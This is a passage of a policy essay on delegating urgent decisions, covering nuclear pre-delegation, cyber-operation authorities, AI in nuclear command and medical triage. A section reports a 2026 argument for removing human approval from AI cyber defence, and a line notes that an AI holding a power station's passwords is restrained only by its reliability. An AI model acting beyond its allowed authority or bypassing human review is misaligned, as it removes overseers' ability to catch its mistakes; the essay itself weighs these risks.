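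That requirement helps only if the weapon can detect that it has reached a limit. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted the tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. It is unclear whether the commander's approval to attack the formation covers a single tank hiding behind a farm. A person on the scene could ask, or could see that the situation no longer fits the order, but a program might treat every tank in the area as part of the original target.

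Advance rules can also spread a mistake, as Robodebt's averaging rule did, because a badly written rule affects every strike that meets its conditions.

Governments can use both advance rules and final approval. Suppose that under good rules two in every hundred strikes are still mistaken, and a ten-minute review catches half of those. The review then prevents one mistaken strike per hundred. When the target is an incoming missile that will hit in forty seconds, the review would come too late, so governments have to rely on advance rules. When the target is a building, a ten-minute delay will rarely matter, and skipping the review would be reckless.

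The time available to review each target also depends on the number of reviewers. Arab News cites reports that Israeli analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day with the help of AI. One officer reviewing 100 targets in an eight-hour shift would have under five minutes for each, while ten officers splitting the same work would have 48 minutes. An army that says it has no time to review its targets may have assigned too few people to review them.

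### Other state decisions

Civil agencies could copy several features of rules of engagement. Under both the Sanremo handbook and the US standing rules, commanders at any level may tighten the rules they receive but can't loosen them. Similarly, any caseworker in a benefits office could send an AI recommendation for full review, but only a senior official could remove a review step. US commanders must also report their restrictions to the defense secretary, so leaders learn where the people using the rules find them too loose.

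The standing rules also usefully separate provisional decisions from lasting ones. A US warship can give immediate temporary refuge to someone in mortal danger who reaches it and asks for protection, but only the president or the secretary of state can grant asylum. Similarly, an AI system could help a housing office place a family in emergency accommodation tonight, while officials take longer to decide on a permanent home.

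The right of self-defence carries over less well to decisions outside war and policing, because the state is rarely under attack there and the people affected are usually its own citizens. A tax office that waits another week for an answer may lose some money, but it doesn't face the danger that a captain does when a missile is approaching. It also shouldn't treat silence as a sign of guilt. Robodebt came close to doing so when it assigned debts to people who hadn't explained a discrepancy, some of whom may never have received the letter asking about it.

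The law of war also accepts that a lawful attack may kill civilians who had no chance to object. A civil agency can usually tell people what it plans to do and hear their side first, so it has much less excuse for failing to do so. Finally, armed forces keep most rules of engagement secret so that enemies can't exploit them. A tax office may need to hide a few fraud checks for the same reason, but people can't challenge a decision if they don't know the rule behind it.

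## Advance authority to use nuclear and cyber weapons

Pre-delegation means that leaders approve an act in advance, under stated conditions, so that nobody needs a new order when those conditions arise. A captain who fires in self-defence relies on this kind of permission. In the 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower gave a few US commanders similar permission to use nuclear weapons in case an attack killed him or cut him off from his forces.

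A nuclear response is a hard test for any rule based on urgency and reversibility. Incoming missiles may leave a president only minutes to decide, and nobody can undo a nuclear explosion. As with opening the gates of the failing dam, this combination seems to call for a plan made in advance. Eisenhower made one, and enough of it is now public to show how such a plan can go wrong.

### Eisenhower's instructions

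The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* sets out the central condition. It was addressed to the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range nuclear bombers. Chosen commanders could use nuclear weapons to defend the United States or its forces "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a stand-in. In terms of the urgency ratio, a commander had to estimate both the decision window and the time needed to get an answer from the president, and could use the weapons only if the window was shorter.

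The heads of the European and Atlantic commands also held this authority, according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). William Burr edits documents for the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets secret records released. The political scientist Peter Feaver and the cyber-security researcher Kenneth Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that up to seven commanders in all could launch nuclear weapons on their own authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford presidencies.

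The instructions covered grave events, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a major assault on major US forces abroad, but not border skirmishes. The assault did not have to be nuclear. Burr points out that if Soviet-led troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a stand-in. Commanders also had to make sure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

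Officials took a long time to write these rules for very fast decisions. Eisenhower signed a general authorisation in May 1957, but Lay explained in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that it had no effect until the Defense Department had drafted detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them. Before approving them in late 1959, Eisenhower tightened the wording himself and objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven senior officers were to read the text, and each would have to certify that he had shown it to nobody.

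By 1964 the instructions covered four emergencies. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, described them in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president first | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Only if the delay would still leave time to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
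| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Only if the delay would still leave time to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US that calls for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Every effort that does not risk losing the command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

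This scheme sorts decisions by urgency and stakes, much as the proposal for AI would. A commander trying to shoot down a bomber has to act before it arrives. Retaliation cannot save a city that has already been destroyed, so the commander has more reason to try to reach the president first. Bundy also reported that Eisenhower considered the decision "very much less serious" when the weapons would hit only military forces.

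That belief is based on the number of people the explosion would kill and leaves out the other side's response. A nuclear weapon that sank a Soviet submarine might have killed a hundred sailors and then started a war that killed millions. The ban on striking Soviet territory after an attack on US forces abroad addressed this danger, but it might not have worked, because Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war, as the National Security Archive notes.

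### Losing contact with the president

The lapse clause and the duty to call the president both depended on working communications. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to prepare every possible means of contact. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible.

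Losing contact is poor evidence of an attack if equipment often fails. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960, later wrote that the link between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii went down for part of almost every day. If a link fails daily for ordinary reasons and a nuclear attack might come once in thirty years, a single failure is about 11,000 times more likely to have an ordinary cause than to result from an attack. The Atlantic instructions were more cautious than acting on a single failure, because every link had to fail and the commander had to authenticate the attack by a set procedure before retaliating. But they still treated the lack of an answer as evidence of an attack.

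Ellsberg also reported that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had passed his authority down to officers at the next level, some of whom regularly lost contact with Hawaii. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower had worried about this and did not want commanders to hand the authority to subordinates without his approval. If Ellsberg was right, the authority reached people the president had never chosen, despite years of careful drafting.

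### Always, never and civilian control

According to Feaver, political leaders want three things from nuclear weapons. Forces must always be able to use them when properly ordered, even after a surprise attack. They must never be used by accident or without authority. And civilians must control them much more tightly than ordinary weapons.

Suppose each warhead has an electronic lock and only the president has the code. This supports civilian control and prevents misuse, but the weapons are useless if the first enemy missile kills him. If a general also has the code, the country can still respond, but it then depends on the general's honesty and judgment. Requiring a second officer to agree makes misuse less likely, but an attack could kill or cut off that officer too.

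Pre-delegation therefore favours readiness over the other two aims. Feaver and Geers explain that a commander who is meant to act when the president is dead must have everything needed to give a valid launch order. He can then also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. Any technical safeguard that prevented this would also stop him in the emergency for which he received the authority.

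The danger grows with the number of people who hold the authority and the years they hold it. If each of seven commanders had a one in a thousand chance per year of using nuclear weapons wrongly, whether from a false report or bad judgment, the chance that at least one would do so over fifteen years would be about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but a government that grants such authority has to believe the true risk is far lower.

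Some commanders gave reasons to worry about advance authority. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. The released instructions, which were issued later, require an attack, not just signs of one. LeMay may have thought he was describing self-defence, but a president might have wanted to telephone Moscow before deciding whether to strike.

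Even so, Feaver and Geers think pre-delegation was better than the alternatives. If the president dies, the law passes the office to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, and so on. An attack on Washington could kill most of these successors at once, and few of them would know the war plans. Command could instead pass automatically to the defense secretary and then down through the generals, but the legal basis for this would be weak, and there could be several "presidents" if someone higher in the line regained contact halfway through a war. Pre-delegation lets an elected president set the limits and keep the legal power. It also costs almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive any attack.

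Senior officials could be vague about who came next in line. When military chiefs briefed Johnson on the instructions in March 1964, an aide noted that if nobody could reach the president or vice president, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara would hold the power. Burr (2012) observes in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that there was no vice president at the time and that the Speaker was next in line by law.

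Britain has used a simpler method. Each prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of every nuclear-armed submarine, with orders to follow after a nuclear attack. The letter stays locked in a safe and is normally destroyed unread. The commander has to work out whether Britain still exists, but the prime minister has already chosen the response, which may be to do nothing.

### From air defence to a full nuclear response

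The case for advance authority was strongest for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped missiles that the US once kept to destroy incoming bombers. Defensive weapons are useful for only a few minutes, so a commander who waits for permission may lose the chance to use them. Using them by mistake would also do less harm. Feaver and Geers point out that these missiles would have exploded mainly over the US and Canada, while offensive weapons would explode on enemy territory and put heavy pressure on the enemy to strike back.

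A weapon that does "less harm" can still harm the people beneath the explosion, whether they are one's own citizens or another country's. Feaver and Geers write that Eisenhower was personally involved in the problem of authority that put allied territory at risk. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected news of the instructions to leak, and thought allies might then try to restrict American nuclear weapons or expel US forces. The people of those countries had no say in the conditions for using the weapons.

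Advance authority to use nuclear weapons began with air defence in 1956, and by 1959 Eisenhower had extended it to retaliation. By the mid-1960s the instructions were code-named Furtherance. The White House's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record that on 14 October 1968 Johnson's advisers told him the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing.

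These orders applied even if only one of the two countries had attacked and, according to Burr, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson's advisers recommended that commanders be able to make a limited response against one country, and that they answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson the change was essential and added, "This was dangerous." All the military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the new instructions the next day.

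The 1968 notes are hard to reconcile with Bundy's 1964 summary, in which retaliation was aimed only at the Soviet Union and an attack on forces abroad could not trigger a strike on Soviet soil. The most likely explanation is that commanders would have carried out whatever war plan existed. The first national nuclear war plan, from 1960, targeted the whole Soviet bloc and China together. General David Shoup, who led the Marine Corps, complained that this was unfair to China if it had done nothing. Most of the text of the Furtherance instructions is still secret, so this explanation is partly a guess.

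A revised war plan of the early 1960s already let the president spare particular countries, but Burr thinks the Furtherance instructions contained no such option until 1968. For about five years, then, a general acting for a dead president would apparently have had orders to do more damage than a living president might have chosen. Officials gave the war plan regular attention because they expected to use it. Few people were allowed to read the emergency instructions, and no emergency ever tested them, which may be why the gap lasted.

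Secrecy also kept voters from judging the policy. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, talked about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons, Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had renewed it six months earlier. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

### Taking the authority back

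Formally, a commander's authority ended as soon as he could reach the president, but Feaver and Geers think returning control to civilians would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

Suppose a president regains radio contact with a commander forty minutes after an attack. The commander first has to verify that the voice is the president's. He can recall bombers that are on their way, but not missiles he has launched. The Atlantic commander's instructions told him to warn his crews that they might be recalled. If the radio then fails again, the commander has to decide whether his advance authority has revived or the president's last orders still bind him. The released passages don't cover this situation.

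Authority of this kind is also slow to disappear in peacetime. Gerald Ford put the emergency instructions into effect again on 9 August 1974, the day he became president, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of them in 1976. Yet when the first documents came out in 1998, unnamed sources told reporters that some elements still existed (Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record still did not show whether pre-delegation survived. A president could at least set an end date, so that the authority would lapse unless a successor renewed it.

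### Making the decision less urgent

Governments authorize the use of nuclear and cyber weapons in advance because there may be too little time to ask the president, or because the president may be unable to respond. These two problems call for different remedies.

Weapons that can survive a first strike can give a president more time to decide whether to retaliate. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, distinguishes situations that leave a president minutes from those that leave hours or days. If an enemy could destroy most US missiles on the ground, the president would have to launch them before the enemy's warheads landed. If enough missiles are on submarines that the enemy can't find, the president can wait, learn who attacked and how badly, and still retaliate the next day. Earlier warning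 and better-prepared advisers also help.

Chambers and colleagues still favor keeping the ability to launch quickly, because they think giving it up would weaken deterrence. They accept that haste raises the risk of miscalculation, but they write that the president "always has the option not to employ nuclear weapons" and can keep gathering information.

Submarines don't help with the second problem. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded in 1978 that a president who was in Washington during an attack could either command the forces until he died or try to escape, but not both. The country would then need a successor who is alive, knows the plans and can reach the forces. Having such a successor reduces the need to let generals decide.

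### When nuclear states hand over control

The political scientist Vipin Narang argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (2019) that every nuclear state at some point gives someone the physical ability to use a weapon, whether or not that person has the authority. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) Narang calls this delegation, and argues that states differ only in when they do it. The crew of a British missile submarine, for example, has everything it needs to launch, but may do so only on the prime minister's orders.

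Some states delegate nuclear launch authority in peacetime, as the United States did during the Cold War and Britain still does with its submarines, because they trust their crews and procedures. Narang thinks Pakistan and North Korea would delegate early in a crisis. Pakistan reportedly keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime, but if India's army mobilised, Pakistan might send short-range nuclear missiles towards the front, where crews could fire them even after losing contact with the leadership. Ten brigadiers, each with a missile battery, might then each have a separate threshold for starting a nuclear war.

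Other states might delegate during a war, if at all. South Africa, which had six nuclear bombs in the 1980s, planned to reveal or test one if it was losing a war, to bring the United States in on its side. China appears to wait the longest to delegate. It has stored warheads apart from missiles and has practised putting them together after a nuclear attack. Its leaders would probably give missile crews the ability to launch only when ordering a launch.

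The claim that all states delegate is therefore a little less striking than it sounds. If China gives its crews the ability to fire and the order to fire together, they never have a choice to make. Narang also allows that South Africa might never have given its military the ability to use a bomb. Much of the evidence is indirect, because states hide these arrangements, and Narang presents several of the classifications as hypotheses. But the comparison shows that states with the same technology don't have to delegate at the same time. China accepts a risk that its forces will fail to respond, while Pakistan, which fears its neighbor's larger conventional army, seems to prefer the risk that someone will fire without permission.

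The distinction between ability and authority matters for software too. A government may forbid an AI system from shutting down a power station without approval, but if the system holds the passwords, only its reliability stops it.

### Blocking and striking back in cyberspace

A cyberattack can unfold faster than a missile attack. Feaver and Geers write that both are fast, can come as a surprise, and involve technology that few political leaders understand. The damage from a cyberattack is often done by the time a commander has gathered evidence on it, so giving a person authority in advance may not be enough, and the defence itself may have to be automatic.

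However, cyberattacks are usually much less destructive than nuclear weapons, and defenders can sometimes undo the effects quickly. A government that responds too slowly will probably survive, so the Cold War argument for pre-delegation, that the country might lose its only chance to respond, is much weaker here. Planning an attack may also take months, which gives defenders chances to notice it before it does any damage.

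Feaver and Geers conclude that commanders should have advance authority mainly to defend their own networks. For example, if an attacker floods a government website with junk traffic, software can discard the traffic before it arrives. The defenders don't need to know who sent it or why. Network administrators already have this authority, so there may be nothing new to delegate.

A government has to know who attacked it before it can strike back. Attackers work through other people's computers, often in countries that won't help an investigation, and may leave false clues. In 2008 malicious code got into the networks of US Central Command, which oversees operations in the Middle East, through a flash drive plugged into a military laptop. Investigators suspected a foreign intelligence agency, perhaps Russia's, but could not be sure. The Pentagon banned flash drives on its computers worldwide,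 a defensive step that didn't require knowing who was responsible.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between blocking and striking. Suppose that blocking a suspicious source gains 20 if the source is hostile and loses 1 if it isn't, because some innocent users lose access for an hour. Blocking is then better than doing nothing if the chance that the source is hostile exceeds about 5 percent. Suppose that also disabling the suspected computer gains another 5 if it is hostile, but loses 95 if it runs a hospital's records. Defenders would then have to be more than 95 percent sure to justify disabling it. Software may often reach 5 percent confidence in a second, while investigators may not reach 95 percent in a year.

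Retaliation can usually wait for a person to decide on it. Feaver and Geers note that Iran may have taken two years to answer Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged its nuclear programme. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures, President Barack Obama promised a response at a time and place of America's choosing.

Feaver and Geers allow for exceptions. If a foreign network is attacking the United States and there is no time to consult anyone before irreparable harm occurs, advance authority might cover a counterstrike on the attacking computer. They would have the military first try to stop only the malicious program, and shut down the whole computer only if that fails. The military could tell the computer's administrator what it was doing. They would require firm identification of the attacker before any significant retaliation.

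These limits are sensible, but a commander who has no time to consult may also have no time to find out what else the targeted computer does. The exception is safest when someone has studied the likely targets beforehand.

Automatic blocking can also do harm, since an attacker can fake traffic from a hospital to get the hospital cut off. Blocks that expire by themselves limit the damage.

### Who may approve a cyber operation

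Obama set rules for US cyber operations in Presidential Policy Directive 20, which he signed in October 2012. According to FCW's *New rules for cyber warfare put the military on the offense* (2012), the directive was meant to settle years of argument among agencies about who could take which actions and with whose permission. The directive was secret, but its text leaked in 2013.

The directive required the president to approve any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious property damage or retaliation against the United States. It also distinguished defensive measures that involve breaking into someone else's computers from those that don't.

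The directive's "Emergency Cyber Action" category covered urgent responses to attacks and imminent threats, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Cyber War Details Revealed*. A department head with the right legal powers could act without the president's prior approval if there was no time to get it. This is close to Eisenhower's 1957 condition for using nuclear weapons, though cyber weapons are much less dangerous.

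President Donald Trump scrapped the directive in August 2018. *Mixed views as Trump scraps Obama order on offensive cyber actions* (Mitchell, 2018) reported that veterans of the Obama administration were worried, while others thought the change would remove bureaucratic hurdles that had weakened deterrence. The replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, is still secret. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that it lets the president delegate well-defined authority to the defense secretary for time-sensitive cyber operations.

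Outsiders can't judge the memorandum without knowing how officials define "time-sensitive". An attack spreading through hospitals is time-sensitive, and so is a chance to break into a foreign network before its owner repairs a flaw. But in the second case the US would lose only an opportunity by waiting, so an attack under way is a much better reason for acting without the president.

Japan's rules are public. In May 2025 its parliament passed legislation on what the government calls active cyber defence, which takes effect in stages up to 2027. The legislation lets the police, and in the gravest cases the armed forces, enter and disable computers that attackers are using, including those abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, but if there is no time, they may act first and notify the commission afterwards.

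Notification is weaker than the after-the-fact authorisation that EU police need for urgent face recognition, because a judge can refuse authorisation. By the time the Japanese commission learns about an urgent operation, the computer may already be out of action. Still, someone outside the police and the armed forces will know about every urgent case and can notice if urgent cases become routine. If the computer is in another country, that country's government may see the operation as a breach of international law, so the limits on countermeasures would matter too.

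### The 2026 argument for machine-speed defence

By 2026 some security specialists thought that even quick human approval took too long. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that AI can observe and analyse an attack almost instantly, but that the whole process still runs at human speed if a person has to decide. It argues that an adversary that removes the person will be much faster.

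The article relies on an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock, which measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall below an hour by the end of that year and below a minute by 2028.

Suppose an agency needs two days to review and test a repair. When attackers took a year, the agency had about 180 times as long as it needed. When they took a month, it had 15 times as long. Now that they take one day, it has half the time it needs, and if they took one hour, it would have about 2% of that time. An agency following procedures that were reasonable five years ago now finishes its review after the first attacks have begun.

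The figures overstate the problem for any one agency, because the first attack anywhere rarely targets that agency. The later dates are also only projections. But AI systems can now find flaws and write attacks that use them with little human help, so attackers may soon reach many more targets on the first day.

The Cipher Brief also argues that if a human reviewer repeats the AI system's work, the government loses most of the time it saved, and if the reviewer doesn't, the purpose of the review is unclear. This is a good objection to having one person approve thousands of alerts, but a less convincing one to a short check for a specific kind of mistake, such as a repair that would switch off the emergency telephone system. The article acknowledges that reviewers in some jobs catch errors that AI systems are bad at recognising.

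A defence that acts at machine speed can make mistakes just as fast. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its protective software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

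Agencies could get much of the speed with less of this risk by letting an AI system install a repair on a few machines first, wait ten minutes, and continue only if those machines still work. The system should also be able to restore the old version without help. With these limits, automatic repairs to a government's own computers seem like a good candidate for fast adoption. This argument doesn't apply to attacks on other people's computers, which the government can't test or restore.

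Even the article doesn't propose full autonomy everywhere. It starts with cyber defence because mistakes there put fewer lives directly at risk than mistakes with missiles and bombs do.

### Human control of nuclear use

Governments have been more cautious about AI and nuclear weapons. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments later that year. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

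Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call this an agreement. The two governments published the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting, which at least showed they shared an intention. The sentence doesn't define human control or provide a way to check whether either side keeps its word. Checking would be hard anyway, because both countries hide how their militaries use AI.

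China may have given up little by making the statement. If Narang is right that China would keep control of its warheads until after a nuclear attack on it, it has less need than most for a machine that responds within minutes. Russia made no such commitment in the 2024 statement, and it inherited the Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, which provided for nuclear retaliation if sensors detected physical signs of a strike.

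Scharre and Depp (2026), who study military uses of AI, call the US–China statement a valuable first step. They say that putting AI into nuclear operations is currently a low priority for the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence and office work, though some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers.

The statement does not specify which human decides or on what conditions, so a government could exclude machines from the decision and still have a very bad rule for the people who make it. If an attack had killed Johnson in 1967 and a general had then followed the Furtherance instructions against both the Soviet Union and China, a human would have controlled the decision.

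Leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to a human also leaves open what information that human relies on. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the 2022 commitment, told ChinaTalk that it was never meant to keep AI out of the whole nuclear command system. He expects AI to improve early warning a great deal, and wants only the decision to use the weapons reserved for the president. But an AI warning system could mislead a president who still makes that decision, as the crew of the Vincennes misled their captain. The 2022 US commitment covers actions critical to "informing" the president as well as carrying out his orders, while the sentence that China accepted covers only the decision to use the weapons.

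## Medical triage

Hospitals write triage rules slowly and apply them fast, to millions of patients a year, and they can count the mistakes. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions were also meant to be applied fast and took more than two years to write, but no commander ever had to follow them, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

Triage is the quick sorting of patients by urgency and, when there isn't enough treatment for everyone, by likely benefit. Doctors and nurses spend years drafting, testing and revising a triage protocol, which a nurse can then apply in minutes. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, triage took 2.4 minutes on average and never more than five. The nurse doesn't have to work out whether a man struggling to breathe should go ahead of a woman with a broken wrist, because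 the people who wrote the protocol have already decided that.

### Sorting casualties after a disaster

A hospital normally tries to give each patient the best care it can. When a train crash or bombing produces more casualties than the hospital can handle, the aim becomes to give the best possible treatment to the greatest number of people, as *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* explains.

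SALT (sort, assess, life-saving interventions, and treatment or transport) is a triage protocol for disasters with many casualties. *Development and validation of SALT Triage method* describes its steps. A rescuer first calls out to the casualties, asking those who can walk to go to a particular place, and then asks the rest to wave. Anyone who walks over has heard and understood the instruction and stood up, so their brain, lungs and circulation are probably working. Rescuers go first to those who neither walk nor wave. Sorting a large crowd this way takes a minute or so, but it is crude. A woman with internal bleeding may walk, and an unhurt father may stay beside his trapped child, so rescuers still need to examine everyone individually.

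The rescuer then gives any quick treatment that may save a life, such as opening a blocked airway, stopping heavy bleeding, using a needle to release air trapped around a lung, or injecting an antidote. This comes before the rating because it can change it. For example, the rescuer tags a man who isn't breathing as dead only if he still doesn't breathe once his airway is open.

For everyone else, the rescuer checks three main signs. Laboured breathing suggests too little oxygen is reaching the blood. A missing pulse at the wrist suggests blood pressure has fallen dangerously. Failure to follow a simple command suggests the brain is injured or short of oxygen. If all three signs are normal and any heavy bleeding has stopped, the casualty is "minimal" if the injuries are minor and "delayed" if they are not. If any sign is abnormal or heavy bleeding continues, the rescuer judges whether the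 person is likely to survive with the help available. Those likely to survive are "immediate". The others are "expectant", and rescuers treat them only after the people they have a better chance of saving.

That last question depends on the number of casualties and ambulances as well as the patient's condition. The same burns could make someone "immediate" after a crash with three casualties and "expectant" after one with three hundred. START, another common protocol, also checks breathing, circulation and mental state, but has only four categories, according to *Decision Support System Proposal for Medical Evacuations in Military Operations*. It has no separate tag for people who are alive but unlikely to survive.

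The evidence for these protocols is thin. *Qualitative Analysis of Surveyed Emergency Responders* concludes that no triage tool has enough scientific support to justify adopting it nationally. Disasters are rare and chaotic, which makes it hard to learn which protocol saves more lives.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Emergency departments see patients every day, so researchers know much more about how well their protocols work. Over 70 percent of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which rates patients from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. To assign a level, a nurse asks up to four questions in a fixed order.

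| Question | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now? | Whether the patient could die within minutes | Yes: level 1 |
| Is the condition high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? | The danger of leaving the patient in the waiting room | Yes: level 2 |
| How many kinds of tests and treatments will the patient need? | The work the department should expect | None: level 5. One: level 4. More: next question |
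| Are the heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen level in a danger zone? | Serious illness that the earlier answers missed | Yes: consider level 2. No: level 3 |

The third question gauges workload by counting the kinds of resource a patient will need. Five blood tests count as one kind, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Tablets and crutches don't count. For the urgency ratio, the first two questions estimate how long the patient can wait, and the third roughly estimates how much work a proper examination will take.

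### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means rating patients as less urgent than they are, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) measured both in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. It compared each rating with the care the patient later received. For example, it counted a visit as undertriage if a level 3 patient needed a life-saving intervention, and generally as overtriage if a level 2 or 3 patient used fewer than two kinds of resources.

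By this measure, nurses misjudged 32.2 percent of visits, undertriaging 3.3 percent and overtriaging 28.9 percent. The 3.3 percent makes triage look safer than it was, because few emergency patients are critically ill. Among patients who turned out to need critical treatment, nurses rated only 65.9 percent at level 1 or 2 and missed about a third.

After adjusting for other differences, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5 percent higher risk of undertriage than White patients. Undertriage rates also varied threefold between hospitals.

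These rates depend on how researchers define a mistake. The study of patients with chest pain or breathlessness found that the Emergency Severity Index overtriaged 65.5 percent, but that figure was based on whether patients later went to a critical care unit. Sax and colleagues also judged ratings in hindsight, so some of their overtriaged patients may have had alarming symptoms that a sensible nurse would have taken seriously. Some undertriaged patients may have become critically ill only after the nurse saw them. The hospitals were also using version 4 of the index, which a revised version replaced in 2023.

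Triage protocols accept more overtriage than undertriage because overtriage usually does less harm. If a nurse mistakes indigestion for a heart attack, the patient takes up a bed and a doctor's time, but a patient whose heart attack is mistaken for indigestion may die in the waiting room. If a missed emergency does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, a nurse should treat a patient as urgent whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 2 percent. Among patients just above that threshold, about 98 percent of the alarms will be false, even though the nurse was right to treat every one of them as urgent.

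The balance changes when treatment is scarce, because each false alarm then delays someone else. Suppose a disaster leaves ten people critically injured, and surgeons can operate on twelve in time. If rescuers tag only the ten as immediate, the surgeons can treat them all. If rescuers also tag twenty people who could have waited, and the surgeons take all thirty in random order, they will reach only four of the ten in time on average. The other six will miss timely surgery, just as if they had been undertriaged. *Qualitative Analysis of Surveyed Emergency Responders* notes that overtriage has been shown to increase deaths in such incidents.

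### Checking the patient again

The first triage rating is provisional, and much of the safety of triage comes from repeating it. Rescuers reassess casualties after first aid, either at the scene or on the way to hospital, and nurses recheck people in the waiting room, whether or not the patients complain. A patient rated level 3 at noon may be level 2 by one o'clock, because the nurse was wrong or the patient has got worse. An "expectant" casualty may become "immediate" when more ambulances arrive.

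Rechecking waiting patients takes fairly little staff time. If 40 people are waiting and a nurse spends 2.4 minutes on each every two hours, the work takes 96 of every 120 minutes, most of one nurse's time. A department that can't spare that nurse should rate patients more cautiously at the start, since nobody will correct an early mistake.

AI models may be worse at revising an assessment as new information arrives than at making a first assessment from a complete file. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 475 written conversations between nurses and patients, most of them generated by a language model. They revealed each conversation in stages and asked for a rating at five points. They scored agreement with the correct rating on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large errors count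 more than small ones. Three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, while the best model scored 0.295. The models' ratings tended to stay anchored to the patient's opening complaint, although the models had done much better when given completed records.

These conversations lasted minutes, so the result doesn't directly show how a model would reassess a patient after two hours in a waiting room. But it is a good reason to test an AI system on information that arrives gradually before trusting it to keep a rating up to date.

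### Scarce ventilators

In a severe influenza pandemic, a hospital may not have enough ventilators for all the patients who can't breathe without one. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) set out who should get one. They aim to save the most lives, and they base the decision only on whether a patient is likely to survive the current illness, not on how long the patient might live afterwards. The task force rejected allocating ventilators first come, first served. It also rejected using old age as a criterion, because that would discriminate against the elderly.

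A triage officer or committee who never meets the patient decides who gets a ventilator, using clinical data from the doctor who examines and treats the patient. The officer gives a red code to patients who will probably recover with a ventilator and die without one, yellow to those whose chances are uncertain, blue to those who will probably die anyway, and green to those who don't need a ventilator. Red patients come first, and yellow patients get any ventilators left over. If several red patients have equal chances, the officer draws lots, except that children may go ahead of adults.

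This separation lets doctors stay loyal to their own patients while someone else compares patients with each other. NCHA's *North Carolina Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources* (2020) requires a similar separation. The drawback is that the officer sees only what the doctor has recorded, not the patient, and so is less likely to notice when the data are wrong.

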